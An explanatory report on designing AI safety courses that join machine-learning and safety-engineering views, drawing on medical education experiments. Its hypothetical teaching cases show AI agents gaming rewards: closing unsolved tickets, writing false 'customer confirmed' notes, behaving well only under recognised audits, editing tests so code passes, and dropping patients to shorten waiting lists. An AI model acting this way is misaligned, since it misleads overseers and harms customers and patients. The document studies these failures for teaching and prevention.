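# Course designs that combine system-level and agent-level views of AI safety

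## The agent-level and the system-level view of AI safety

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. University courses on the subject draw on two bodies of work that developed separately, one in machine learning and the other in safety engineering. Machine learning researchers study a model, including what it learned to do in training and what it does when conditions change. Safety engineers, who work to prevent accidents in aircraft and chemical plants, study a whole operation, including its staff, procedures and budget.

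In the agent-level view, safety depends on what an AI model or agent has learned to pursue and how it behaves, including under pressure or when unobserved. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a message or changing a record. In the system-level view, safety depends on the whole system of AI, people, procedures, organizations and incentives. The two views lead to different responses to the same problem, and instructors have tried several ways of fitting both into one course.

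Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support. In training, the developers reward the agent for every ticket, or customer request, that it closes. In its first month at work, the agent closes 1,000 tickets, but 300 of those customers still have the problem they wrote in about.

### The 300 tickets as a fact about the agent

A machine-learning researcher would probably look first at the reward, which gives one point per closed ticket whether or not the customer was helped. Suppose the agent can solve a hard ticket with probability p and otherwise leaves it open. An honest attempt then earns p points on average, while sending a stock reply and closing the ticket earns 1. Since p is below 1 for any hard ticket, training pushes the agent towards the stock reply, and more strongly on harder tickets. On easy tickets the two policies earn about the same, so the agent looks fine there.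 Over the month, the agent scores 1,000 out of 1,000 but helps 700 customers.

Researchers call this specification gaming, behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks calls it "proxy gaming" because the agent pursues closures, a stand-in for the solved problems people cared about.

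Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but fails in new conditions, can also produce the same 300 bad tickets. Suppose the developers had rewarded the agent only when a customer confirmed the fix, which is a sound reward, but nearly all the training tickets were password resets. Sending a link and closing the ticket solved those, so the agent may have learned to do that and kept doing it with billing disputes after launch. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher can score the 300 tickets with the original training reward. If they earn full marks, the reward was wrong, and if they earn nothing, the reward was fine but the training tickets were too narrow.

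Deceptive behaviour is worse because it makes the evidence unreliable. An agent behaves deceptively when it leaves its overseers with a false belief that helps it achieve whatever it has learned to pursue. The support agent might write "customer confirmed" on tickets where no customer did, or it might handle tickets properly when it recognises an audit and close the rest unsolved. An ordinary test would then sample only the good conduct, which is why the definition above includes behaviour "when unobserved".

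The agent-level remedies all change the model or how it is tested. The developers could reward confirmed fixes, train on a wider mix of tickets, and run checks that the agent cannot distinguish from real work.

### The 300 tickets as a fact about the company

A safety engineer would start from the harm and work back to its causes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for engineers, begins with losses, meaning anything of value that stakeholders find it unacceptable to lose. For the support desk, these are the customers' money and time, and the company's reputation. The next step is to identify the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. A reasonable hazard here is "tickets stand as solved while the customers' problems continue". The handbook warns against naming a component in a hazard, so "the agent games its reward" would not qualify.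 It is a possible cause, and the analysis turns to causes later. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint that no ticket may stand as solved while the problem continues. A backup constraint requires that if a ticket does stand as solved while the problem continues, somebody must find out and reopen it.

Then the engineer draws the control structure, a map of who can act on whom and what information comes back. Executives set targets for the support manager, the manager sets the agent's metric and can switch it off, and the agent acts on tickets. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things that any controller, human or automatic, needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an adequate model of it. The manager had the power to act but largely lacked the other three. An executive who wanted to cut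 the support desk's costs had chosen closed tickets as the goal. Customer surveys went to the marketing department, so the manager saw only closures and came to believe that closed meant solved. Monitoring software raised alerts about customers who wrote in twice with the same complaint, but the engineer on call muted the alerts because most that month had been false alarms and nobody was assigned to read them.

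The map should also include incentives. If the manager's bonus depends on the closure count, the manager and the agent are rewarded for the same thing. Leveson and Thomas count an organization's incentive structure among the controls on human behaviour, alongside regulation, insurance and culture. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's point that systems tend to drift predictably towards higher risk, particularly under cost pressure. Here, the company might see excellent closure figures and let go of the two people who used to read a sample of closed tickets.

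Those two people were part of a defence in depth, a set of protective barriers arranged so that one failure does not lead to harm. Suppose three independent checks each miss one false closure in ten. Together they miss one in a thousand, or fewer than one of the 300. This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If all three skip any ticket marked "closed", they miss all 300. Hendrycks lists defence in depth among the principles of safe design. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is more sceptical and chooses cases that support her view. The Bhopal chemical plant in India had many such barriers, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and someone had switched off the refrigeration. At Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014, the protective devices all worked as designed, but an automatic protection system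 that closed to keep liquid out of the flare also trapped gas, and the reactor exploded.

Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), presented in *Engineering a Safer World*, is meant for cases like Moerdijk. It treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system and not only as broken parts. Older methods trace a chain of failures and put barriers between the links. STAMP includes those chains but adds harmful interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. The handbook uses the Mars Polar Lander as a standard example. Sensors on its legs gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software, whose requirements did not mention this signal, took it for touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Risk in STAMP depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, whereas traditional analysts multiply the probability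 of failures by their severity. To analyse hazards with STAMP, analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). They define losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out why someone or something might take them. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, and more. However, Leveson concedes that scientific comparisons are few and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses.

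System-level remedies change how the company works. Somebody outside the support desk should choose the metric, the manager should see the survey results, and a named person should answer the alerts.

### What each account leaves out

The researcher's account leaves out why anyone chose closures as the metric and why 300 customers went unhelped before anybody noticed. Even if the agent is retrained perfectly and put back on the same desk, the next bad metric will go unnoticed for just as long.

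The engineer's account is also incomplete, because it explains how the bad closures went unnoticed but not why the agent produced them or whether it will do something similar once the metric changes. If the company follows the engineer's advice, sends customer ratings to management, and then uses those ratings as the new reward, the agent may learn to coax high ratings out of people whose problems it hasn't solved. STPA can cover this, since its last step is to identify why an unsafe action might occur. But the analyst has to know that trained models behave this way to include it.

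*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, includes a constraint that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is a system-level requirement, but no one can check it without agent-level measurements of the model.

### Words that change meaning

Students also meet the same words in both literatures, often with no warning that the sense has moved.

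| Word | Agent-level sense | System-level sense |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The model avoids harmful outputs and actions | The whole operation stays out of hazardous states |
| Control | Overseers can constrain, correct or stop the model, even if it works against them | Any means of enforcing a constraint: design, procedure, law, culture, incentives |
| Robustness | The model behaves well on unusual or hostile inputs | The operation prevents harm even when the model or a person errs |
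| Failure | The model does something its developers did not intend | A part stops doing its specified job; losses can happen without this |
| Alignment | The model's learned goals match what people intend | The goals, incentives and beliefs of designers, operators and affected people fit together |

"Failure" is the term most likely to cause confusion. The support agent plainly failed in agent-level terms, but not in Leveson's, because it did what its specification rewarded and the fault lies in the specification.

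The dispute over the meaning of "safety" is less settled. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by 96 experts, defines the safety of an AI system mainly by its outputs. He argues that safety is a property of whole systems, and that a model on its own can be reliable but not safe. Aviation weather models make wrong forecasts, yet flights stay safe because crews have live measurements and are trained for sudden changes. An accurate facial-recognition system does harm reliably when people use it maliciously. Both examples seem right, and they show that a reliable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The model can still matter a great deal, however, especially if it can act to defeat the safeguards around it.

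*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) brings together the two senses of "control" by using STPA to organize concerns about AI escaping human control. The paper acknowledges that if a superintelligent system turned out to be uncontrollable, nobody could build an effective control structure. In that case, a property of the agent would determine whether system-level control was possible.

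Usage varies even within one research community. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology and found substantial variation in what "safety", "values" and "fairness" meant. When it labelled what each paper was aligning its system towards, the most common label was "underspecified".

### Three distinctions that look similar

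The system-level view includes both technical work and governance, so the distinction between the agent-level and system-level views is not the same as "technical versus governance". STPA analysts draw formal models of feedback loops, which is technical work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that STAMP also brings regulation and management into the engineering analysis. Dobbe objects that the working groups drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separated technical from non-technical matters, and so lost sight of how they interact.

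The agent-level and system-level views both apply to present and future harms, so "present versus future harms" doesn't distinguish them either. The support agent games its reward today, which is an agent-level problem. Analysts using STPA, a system-level method, are already studying loss of control over systems that do not exist yet.

The distinction between safety and ethics comes closest to the one between the agent-level and system-level views, but the two are not the same. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety researchers often attribute failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. But ethics researchers are asking whose interests a system serves, and one can ask that at either level. In predictive policing, one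 of Dobbe's cases, applying a fairness metric to the model's predictions is ethics at the agent level. It does nothing about officers who over-police certain neighbourhoods and whose arrest records then become new training data. An engineer could also correctly apply STPA, a system-level method, to a bank's trading losses without considering justice.

### The instructor's problem

A course may have only ten or twelve weeks for this material. Hendrycks takes eight chapters and nearly 500 pages to cover it, with about sixty pages each for "Single-Agent Safety" and "Safety Engineering", and writes for readers who have studied neither AI nor philosophy. A class of students with different backgrounds is also hard to pace. A computer science student follows the argument about p in a minute but may never have read an accident report, while a policy student may have read dozens but need an hour to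 learn what a reward is.

The readings give little help in relating the two views, because their authors seldom engage with one another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, observe that alignment methods deal only with technical components such as data and training algorithms, while research on sociotechnical systems (people and machines studied together) is more concerned with societal ones such as governance. Nobody seems to have counted citations between alignment research and safety engineering, and the nearest counts are for safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers from those two fields and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the tensions between them. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 papers and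 found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Neither figure carries over directly, because both describe a different divide, but it would be surprising if alignment researchers and accident investigators were much closer. An instructor who assigns a paper on reward design and, weeks later, an accident report should expect neither to mention the other, and will need class time to relate them.

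## What makes a course coherent, and how to test it

A syllabus lists what a course teaches and when, so three different kinds of course can look alike. A course covers both the system-level and agent-level views if students read something on each. It places them next to each other if the readings fall in the same week, or if a machine-learning researcher and a safety engineer teach side by side. It connects them if students learn how a fact about the agent affects a conclusion about the organization, or the reverse. A coherent course connects the views, so its students can use both on one problem and explain how a finding in one changes a conclusion in the other. Connection is the hardest of the three to see in a syllabus.

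Medical educators have long tried to join laboratory science to clinical practice, and they have a scale for how a school arranges its teaching. *Integrating basic sciences into clerkship rotation utilizing Kern’s six-step model* (2024) describes this scale, Ronald Harden's "integration ladder", whose steps run from subject-based to integrated teaching. AI safety courses would fit on a similar ladder. Near the bottom, one lecturer teaches reward design and another teaches accident analysis, and neither knows what the other covers. In the middle, they agree to discuss the same incident in the same week. Near the top, the course is organized around the incident instead of separate subjects, and students draw on whatever they need to explain it.

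The ladder is useful for describing a course, but a school can move up it just by rearranging lectures. *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning* (Lisk, Agur and Woods, 2016) treats integration as something that happens in the learner, not in the curriculum. If this is right, the only way to tell whether a course is coherent is to test its students.

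### Three tests

No AI safety course appears to have published a measure of this kind, so the three tests below were made for this report, and nobody has validated them. An example helps explain them. A payroll company has an AI agent that fixes bugs, and its developers reward it whenever the software's automated tests pass. In one month, the agent makes 40 changes that edit the test instead of fixing the bug. The release manager sees that every test has passed and ships the changes, and some employees get the wrong pay.

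**Translation.** Can a student describe this failure in both vocabularies and say what each description leaves out? In agent-level terms, it is specification gaming, because passing tests was a stand-in for working software, but that doesn't explain why nobody noticed. In system-level terms, the hazard is that faulty payroll software is in use and marked as tested, and the release manager's only source of information was one the agent could rewrite. This description leaves out why the agent rewrote it. A weak answer only swaps the nouns, turning "the reward was wrong" into "the company's metric was wrong". That describes the same cause twice and omits the release manager's reliance on information the agent could rewrite.

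**Inference.** A fact from one view should be able to change the student's conclusion in the other. Suppose she recommends that an engineer read a random 5% of the agent's changes. With 40 doctored changes in the month, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%, so the engineer has an 87% chance of catching the problem. The examiner then tells her that the agent never edits tests on changes labelled "review", and that the company's software adds this label to the sampled changes before the agent starts work. The chance of catching the problem falls to zero, and she should now recommend drawing the sample after the agent has finished its work.

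The test should also check whether students revise their judgment of the agent when they learn new facts about the system around it. Suppose a student decides that the agent is deceptive because its notes to the release manager never mention the edited tests. He then learns that the company's software cuts every note to 100 characters and that the full notes, still on a server, list every edit, so he no longer has his evidence for deception. A few of the new facts, such as which cloud provider hosts the agent, should give students no reason to change their answers. Otherwise, students will learn that the examiner always wants a revision.

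One test is whether students apply both views to a new case without being told to. Psychologists call this transfer, the use of something learned in one setting on a new problem. The case should look different from those in the course, such as a hospital instead of a payroll company, and the question should be neutral, such as "What should the hospital do?" An exam at the end of an AI safety course is already a large hint, so the best version would come weeks later, perhaps as a memo in another course. Some cases should need only one view, to identify students who have learned a template and write a paragraph on each view every time.

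A student can pass the translation test and fail the inference test by writing two accurate but unrelated paragraphs. Student evaluations, such as those Harvard collects, can't detect this, because they record what students thought of a course and not what they can do after it.

### What real AI courses connect

In the work-in-progress paper *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (June 2026), Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris come closest to testing whether real courses connect their parts. They coded course materials for technical systems, societal harms and workforce competencies, meaning professional skills such as communication and collaboration across disciplines. They then checked whether each course tied the harms it covered to specific technical mechanisms, and whether it assessed the competencies.

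The researchers started with three courses from one AI degree programme and looked for more in outside collections, including a registry of 335 courses. Sixteen qualified, and the paper reports in-depth mappings of six, including the original three.

Technical coverage was generally strong, though some courses taught machine-learning methods in detail while others discussed AI tools and platforms more broadly. The treatment of harms was uneven. Human-Centered AI and Computational Ethics for NLP (natural language processing) traced harms to choices about design, data, models or evaluation. Social Technology Design criticised whole platforms, for example over surveillance and content moderation, but did not always trace the harms to such choices. Across the sample, courses with more algorithmic depth often explained harms more clearly but gave less attention to governance practice. The more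 critical courses discussed harms at length but did not fully explain how they arose. Courses connected systems, harms and skills best when a single case or project required all three.

All six courses addressed societal harms, but this shows little because Zare and colleagues only included courses that did. They describe patterns without counting them, and they acknowledge that public course materials may not match what happens in the classroom. Their categories only roughly match the agent-level and system-level views. For example, a lecturer can discuss the harm from a biased hiring model at length without looking at how the employer uses it. Still, their notion of connection is close to the inference test. They require a course to make clear how technical, organizational and social decisions interact, but they don't require every harm to have an algorithmic cause.

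Zare and colleagues' most useful finding for instructors is probably that courses rarely named or graded competencies, which were usually implied in projects and presentations. If AI safety courses do the same, students may spend weeks discussing how the system-level and agent-level views fit together but be graded on something else.

### Experiments with medical and dental students

Medical schools have struggled with a similar problem for about a century. They traditionally teach anatomy and physiology first and clinical practice later, and many students never connect the two. In medical education, unlike in AI safety, researchers have run controlled experiments on this problem.

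A student can memorise that a stroke in the brainstem causes double vision, or she can learn that the nerves controlling the eye muscles arise there and that a patient sees double when those nerves fail. *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis* (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2005) compared the two kinds of learning in 36 undergraduates, using four nerve and muscle disorders. Some students learned how the underlying mechanism produces the symptoms, and others learned how probable each symptom is in each disease. In a summary of this line of research, Lisk and colleagues report that students who learned the mechanisms diagnosed more accurately a week later than students who learned only signs and symptoms.

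That leaves open whether the connection helped or only the extra science did. In *Cause and Effect*, Kulasegaram, Manzone and colleagues (2015) separated the two in the experiment most relevant to course design. They randomly assigned first-year students, mostly in medicine, to four groups, and 94 finished. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to read about four disorders. One group read only the clinical features. Two groups read a paragraph of basic science and a paragraph of clinical features on the same page, in opposite orders. The fourth, the causal group, read the same content rewritten so that the science explained the symptoms. All the students then diagnosed 12 written cases, choosing among the four disorders, and 12 more a week later.

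At first the four groups did about equally well. After a week the causal group had lost the least. The students who had read only clinical features, or had read them before the science, had lost 20% or more. Those who had read the science first lost less but still did worse than the causal group. Kulasegaram and colleagues compare two paragraphs on one page to two lectures in one week, and say that back-to-back lectures don't guarantee integration. The study had only about two dozen students per group and a p-value just under 0.03 for the difference in decline, so it would be worth repeating with more students.

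A memory quiz in the same experiment did not detect the effect. Average scores fell from 73% to 68% over the week with no significant difference between groups, and students who remembered more did not diagnose better. An AI safety exam that tests definitions of "specification gaming" and "hazard" could easily miss a similar effect.

Dental researchers found this advantage earlier. Baghdady and colleagues taught 51 dental students to recognize four easily confused bone abnormalities on X-rays, with the science either built into the description of the image or taught separately. According to *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning* (2023), the students with integrated teaching diagnosed more accurately, both immediately and a week later. *The Role of Basic Sciences in Diagnostic Oral Radiology* (Baghdady, Pharoah and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier experiment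 that compared teaching basic science with teaching a list of features, either alone or with a fixed procedure for analysing the image. The students who learned the science did better than both other groups, again immediately and after a week.

The comparison with a fixed procedure matters for any course that teaches STPA, because students can easily learn it as a series of forms to fill in. Cheung, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Why Content and Cognition Matter* that teaching clinical trainees why each step of a procedure is there, along with how to do it, can help them retain the skill and adapt it to new problems.

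Lisk and colleagues report the most complete scores, from 43 massage therapy students who learned about four hand conditions. One group learned the clinical features with their anatomical causes, while the other learned the features without the causes and filled the time with some epidemiology and treatment.

| Measure | Features with causes | Features alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, immediately | 73% | 58% |
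| Diagnosis, after one week | 65% | 46% |
| Memory of features, immediately | 66% | 47% |
| Memory of features, after one week | 58% | 51% |
| Written justification, after one week (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.9 | 3.1 |

These gaps are large, but they are harder to interpret than the one in *Cause and Effect* because the control group got no basic science. The causal group also started with a higher score on a test of prior knowledge, 48% against 39%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with groups this small, the analysis could have missed a real difference.

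The justification test is worth copying. The researchers told students the correct diagnosis and asked them to explain it to the patient in writing. Students who had learned the causes tended to name a feature that distinguished the disease, although they also named wrong ones. The other students tended to name a correct feature that several of the diseases shared. Their answers resemble the weak translation answer above, which contains nothing false but misses what matters.

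Both this study and *Cause and Effect* retested students after a week, and AI safety instructors should probably do something similar. Mylopoulos (2020) warns that teaching designed to prepare students for later learning may bring no benefit on an immediate test, which may lead educators to doubt its value. An instructor who tries a connected course once and compares final exams could then abandon it.

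### Learning by comparing cases

In the medical experiments, the teacher supplied the connection. Students can also find one themselves if they have two cases to compare. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, tested this with novices learning negotiation strategies. In the first experiment, students who compared cases did better than those who had no case study. In the second, students who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. In the third, the more help students got with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. Reviewing the wider research, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get people to apply an underlying pattern to new situations. They found the evidence for alternatives such as self-explanation inconsistent.

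A course could ask students to compare two cases as well as two views of one case. For example, it could pair the payroll agent with a hospital agent whose developers reward it for short waiting lists, and which removes any patient who misses a phone call. Although one case is about software and the other about medicine, both agents can alter the record their overseers use to judge them. A student who recognizes this has already connected the two views, because it combines a fact about what training rewarded with a fact about who sees what.

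The third negotiation experiment suggests that "discuss these two cases" is too vague an instruction. The University of Toronto's *Cognitive Integration Questions* is a teaching tool that helps tutors of case-based medical classes draw out cause-and-effect links between basic and clinical science. An AI safety tutor might ask why training rewarded the shortcut, and then why the shortcut went unnoticed at work. The negotiation experiments didn't address whether comparison works as well when the shared pattern spans two fields.

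### How far the results carry over to AI safety

The medical results apply only if both bodies of knowledge are relevant to the same cases. They seem to be, since even when a support agent closes unsolved tickets, its training offers one explanation and the company offers another.

Medicine also has settled causal links, so a teacher can write the paragraph on double vision and expect it to be true. A few links in AI safety are about as firm. For example, if editing a test earns the same reward as fixing a bug and is easier, training will favour the edit. But researchers disagree about whether an agent that games its tests today is evidence that a more capable one would resist oversight, and about whether organizational controls would work if it did. An instructor who wrote a causal paragraph on either question would be teaching an opinion as fact. Kulasegaram and colleagues acknowledge a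 similar limit in medicine, where many disorders have complex social and structural causes and the mechanisms of some diseases are poorly understood.

One way around this is to teach disputed links as conditionals. For example, if an agent can recognize an audit, its conduct in audits is weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere. A student can work that out and redesign the audit accordingly, whatever she thinks about how many agents can recognize audits, and the inference test requires only that. She could then say what evidence would show whether the condition holds, which is a better exercise than reciting a mechanism.

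Scoring is also difficult. Each medical case had one right answer out of four, but several recommendations to the payroll company might be defensible. The inference test partly avoids this problem because the examiner writes the case and fixes the facts, and can judge whether the student's conclusion moved in the right direction. Longer answers could be scored as in the justification test, where two raters scored every answer on a written scale without knowing which teaching the student had received, and agreed closely.

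Explanations can also mislead an examiner. In *The articulation of integration of clinical and basic sciences in concept maps*, groups of experts (experienced clinicians and scientists) and groups of trainees drew diagrams of how clinical and basic science fit together. The trainees' diagrams made more of the links explicit, though the experts presumably still knew them. A strong AI safety student might likewise write a short, correct recommendation and lose marks for not spelling out both views, which is a reason to score her decision as well as her explanation.

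The subject matter is a bigger worry. *Reconsidering Basic* observes that earlier studies used a limited range of traditional biomedical sciences, such as anatomy and physiology, and considers adding the behavioural and social sciences. Much of the system-level view belongs with those additions, so experiments on teaching anatomy and physiology are fairly weak evidence about how to teach budgets and incentives.

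In medicine, explanation also runs mainly from basic science to symptoms, with diagnosis as the goal. In AI safety, the organization and the agent each help explain the other. The payroll company's choice of reward shaped the agent, and the agent's edits then shaped what the release manager believed. Neither view is the "basic science" of the other, so an instructor can't use the better scores of students who read the science first to decide whether to start with agents or organizations. Kulasegaram and colleagues' explanation for those scores may be more useful. They suggest that students who read the clinical features first may have judged the science less important and given it less attention. A policy student who has just spent three weeks on industrial disasters might do the same with reward functions.

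The experiments were also much shorter than a ten-week course, with half an hour of reading and a week's delay. When Kulasegaram and colleagues reviewed earlier research, they found the most convincing evidence in studies of single teaching sessions, and whole programmes are much harder to evaluate. The experiments are therefore more useful for planning one class than for planning a term. Sivapragasam (2016), in *Basic science in integrated curricula*, gives a medical student's account of reform at one school. The school cut the volume of basic science and taught it close to clinical science, found that closeness alone wasn't enough, and went back to make the connections explicit. This is only one person's account, but it agrees with the experiments. *Adaptive Expertise in Undergraduate Pharmacy Education* (2023) reports that health schools commonly build integrated programmes but neglect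 integration within individual sessions, and that educators often leave students to make the connections themselves.

### The case for keeping the views apart at first

A course can combine both views without introducing both on the first day. Students who don't yet know what a reward is can't say what the agent-level view leaves out. They may also confuse the two senses of "failure" or "control" if they meet both in one lecture.

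The medical studies give this argument some support. In Lisk and colleagues' experiment, the integrated lesson came after a good deal of separate teaching. Every student had already taken an introductory anatomy course, and before the main lesson they all worked through a tutorial on the hand, which they had to repeat if they scored below 86% on the quiz. *Basic science knowledge underlies clinical science knowledge and clinical problem solving* (2024), a study of veterinary education, found that newly acquired basic science knowledge predicted clinical problem-solving only indirectly, through other knowledge, including clinical science. If AI safety is similar, a student may get little practical use out of reward design until she also knows something about how organizations work. The veterinary study is correlational, however, so it can't show which order of teaching is best.

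It is much less clear how long to keep the views apart. The hand tutorial was a brief preliminary, but it followed a longer anatomy course. A long separation has a drawback in a ten-week course, because an instructor who first joins the views in week nine has no time to find out whether the connection lasts. A cautious plan would be to teach one view on a single case until students pass a short quiz on that view's terms, then teach the other view on the same case and set an inference question straight afterwards. That could fit into the first three weeks, with a second inference question on a new case later in the term.

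## Separate modules in one course

In a course made of separate modules, each view has its own block of weeks, usually with its own readings and sometimes its own teacher. A ten-week course might spend five weeks on how models learn and misbehave, then five on accidents, organizations and law. Textbooks separate the views by chapter, though readers can skip chapters or change the order.

Parallel tracks separate the views further, because each student takes only one track. After a shared first week, the computer scientists might study reward design while the policy students study regulation, and the two groups might not meet again until a closing session. Neither group learns the other view in its own track, so the course depends almost entirely on its joint sessions to connect the two.

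### Intro to ML Safety

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, released a free online course on machine learning safety called Intro to ML Safety. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the course's creators wanted it to work like an ordinary university course, with lectures, readings and assignments. They intended it for people who already knew machine learning but didn't necessarily worry about existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's future.

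After some background on deep learning, the course begins with safety engineering. Its creators were unsure how closely AI safety resembles making cars, planes or software safe, so they started with general lessons that have applied in many industries, including those like information security where engineers face hostile opponents.

The course's published *Schedule* lists 23 lectures. Two are background, and the last five are on existential risk. The other 16 fall into five blocks.

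| Block | Lectures | Topics | Coding assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | 3 | Breaking risk into factors, accident models, rare extreme events | 0 |
| Robustness | 2 | Hostile and unusual inputs | 1 |
| Monitoring | 5 | Anomalies, uncertainty, transparency, hidden and emergent behaviour | 2 |
| Alignment | 3 | Honesty, aversion to power, machine ethics | 1 |
| Systemic safety | 3 | Better decisions, cyberdefence, cooperation between AI systems | 0 |

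The course covers the system-level view mainly in its opening block, where STAMP is the last of nine topics listed for a single lecture. Despite their name, the "systemic safety" lectures are mostly about what machine learning can do for institutions, such as improving their forecasts or detecting intruders. Students write code for robustness, monitoring and alignment but not for the other two blocks. Coding probably wouldn't suit accident analysis, but students could practice STAMP through an exercise of similar weight, such as drawing the control structure of a real product.

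### The risk equation as a bridge

The course's creators did plan a connection between the blocks. In the first one, students learn to break risk into three factors:

Risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard

*Summary of ML Safety Course*, a set of lecture notes, uses flu to explain the factors. The hazard is how common and severe the flu is, exposure is how often someone meets possible carriers, and vulnerability is whatever makes a person more susceptible, such as old age. Three of the later blocks each address one factor, with alignment reducing the hazard, monitoring reducing exposure, and robustness reducing vulnerability.

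In his later textbook, Hendrycks splits the hazard into probability and severity, and adds up the risk from every hazardous event h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

He uses this to convey that the risk rises with each factor and disappears if any factor is zero. He doesn't claim it is mathematically rigorous.

In the support desk example, the agent falsely closes 30% of its 1,000 monthly tickets. Suppose that a false closure costs a customer $50 unless she can get the problem fixed some other way, and that 40% of customers can't. The monthly risk is 0.3 × $50 × 1,000 × 0.4, or $6,000. If the developers retrain the agent and halve its false closures, the risk falls to $3,000. If the company instead opens a telephone line that halves the share of customers with no other way to get the problem fixed, the risk also falls to $3,000. The equation connects the two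 views here because students can use the same unit to compare a change to the model with a change to the company.

However, the factors can affect one another. Suppose the manager sees the retrained agent's better results and gives it another desk's tickets, raising its total to 2,000 a month. The risk is now 0.15 × $50 × 2,000 × 0.4, which is $6,000 again, although the agent makes half as many mistakes per ticket. A student can use the equation to calculate the effect of the extra tickets, but not to predict that the manager will assign them. A control structure might help her predict this, because it includes the manager and his beliefs about the agent. STAMP could therefore help students anticipate such changes, if they were still using it when they reached the later blocks.

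The equation also has no factor for systemic safety, which the lecture notes describe only as reducing risk generally. All three factors correspond to research on models.

The word "hazard" also changes meaning. In the equation, a hazard is a source of danger, and if alignment reduces it, the model's goals must be part of the hazard. For Leveson and Thomas, a badly learned goal is only a possible cause of a hazard. Students who move from the equation to STPA need someone to point out this difference.

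### One engineer's review

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a long review by an oil and gas engineer who had experience of industrial safety but had never worked in machine learning. The reviewer watched the videos and browsed the review questions soon after the course came out, and offered many of the criticisms as ways a participant might misunderstand the material. The review includes replies from Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course. The reviewer liked the practical approach and the lecture on accident models, especially its explanation of why simple chains of cause and effect don't describe complex systems well.

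The reviewer struggled to see why each research area belonged to its factor. Greater vulnerability makes an accident's consequences worse, and the reviewer didn't see how a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions would help with that. The reviewer also thought exposure should mean contact with a hazard that is present, whereas monitoring reveals a hazard that might otherwise stay hidden. Only the placement of alignment made sense, provided the hazard was a "misaligned proxy goal".

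The objection about vulnerability seems right, and the later textbook shows where the difficulty comes from. Hendrycks explains vulnerability with a slippery floor, where it depends on the age and bone density of the person who falls. On the next page, he describes robustness research as reducing "the vulnerability of AIs to adversarial attacks", which makes the model the vulnerable party instead of the person. A model that attackers can't fool is less likely to cause an accident, but its users are just as vulnerable if one happens.

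Woodside comes close to answering the objection about exposure in a reply to another point. The course used a bow tie diagram, which has preventive measures on the left of an accident and recovery measures on the right. The reviewer thought that its monitoring measures were on the wrong side, because an alarm that detects a wet floor warns people to walk around it but doesn't soften a fall. Woodside replied that anomaly detection could also find situations in which an AI system would be dangerous, and then stop people from using it there. Monitoring reduces exposure only if the system is actually withdrawn from those situations. Whether somebody withdraws it, or sets up a rule that does so automatically, depends on the organization. The support desk had alerts too, but the engineer on call had muted them. Explaining the monitoring block's place in the equation therefore requires the system-level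 view.

The reviewer approved of how the course presented STAMP, but didn't see it applied elsewhere and struggled to understand its relevance. One reason was that there was not yet an AI accident to investigate on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Instructors now have real AI incidents to work with, which weakens this reason but doesn't address the complaint that the course dropped STAMP after one lecture.

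Woodside doesn't address the factors or STAMP in his replies, but he does defend other connections. When the reviewer doubted that systemic safety was a separate protective barrier, Woodside answered that some kinds are, such as preventing attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. When the reviewer asked what cyberdefence had to do with AI safety, Woodside said that thieves could steal a responsible developer's models and use them irresponsibly. In both answers, a model's capabilities affect how well its owner must guard it. A course could have students work out this connection.

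The review comes from only one reader, who lacked the machine-learning background the course assumes and read it when several chapters were unfinished. But the reviewer already knew accident models from work, which gave them a head start on half of the material. If this reviewer finished without seeing what STAMP was for, a computer science student who is new to STAMP may miss its purpose too.

The review also contains some evidence in favour of modules, because the engineer connected the two views in one place. It proposes a new bow tie diagram that builds a fact about models, that they can develop unexpected capabilities, into a plan for an organization. Developers screen for these capabilities and scale models up gradually, and a working off switch limits the harm if those measures fail. However, the engineer probably learned to connect the views more from years of industrial practice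 than from the course.

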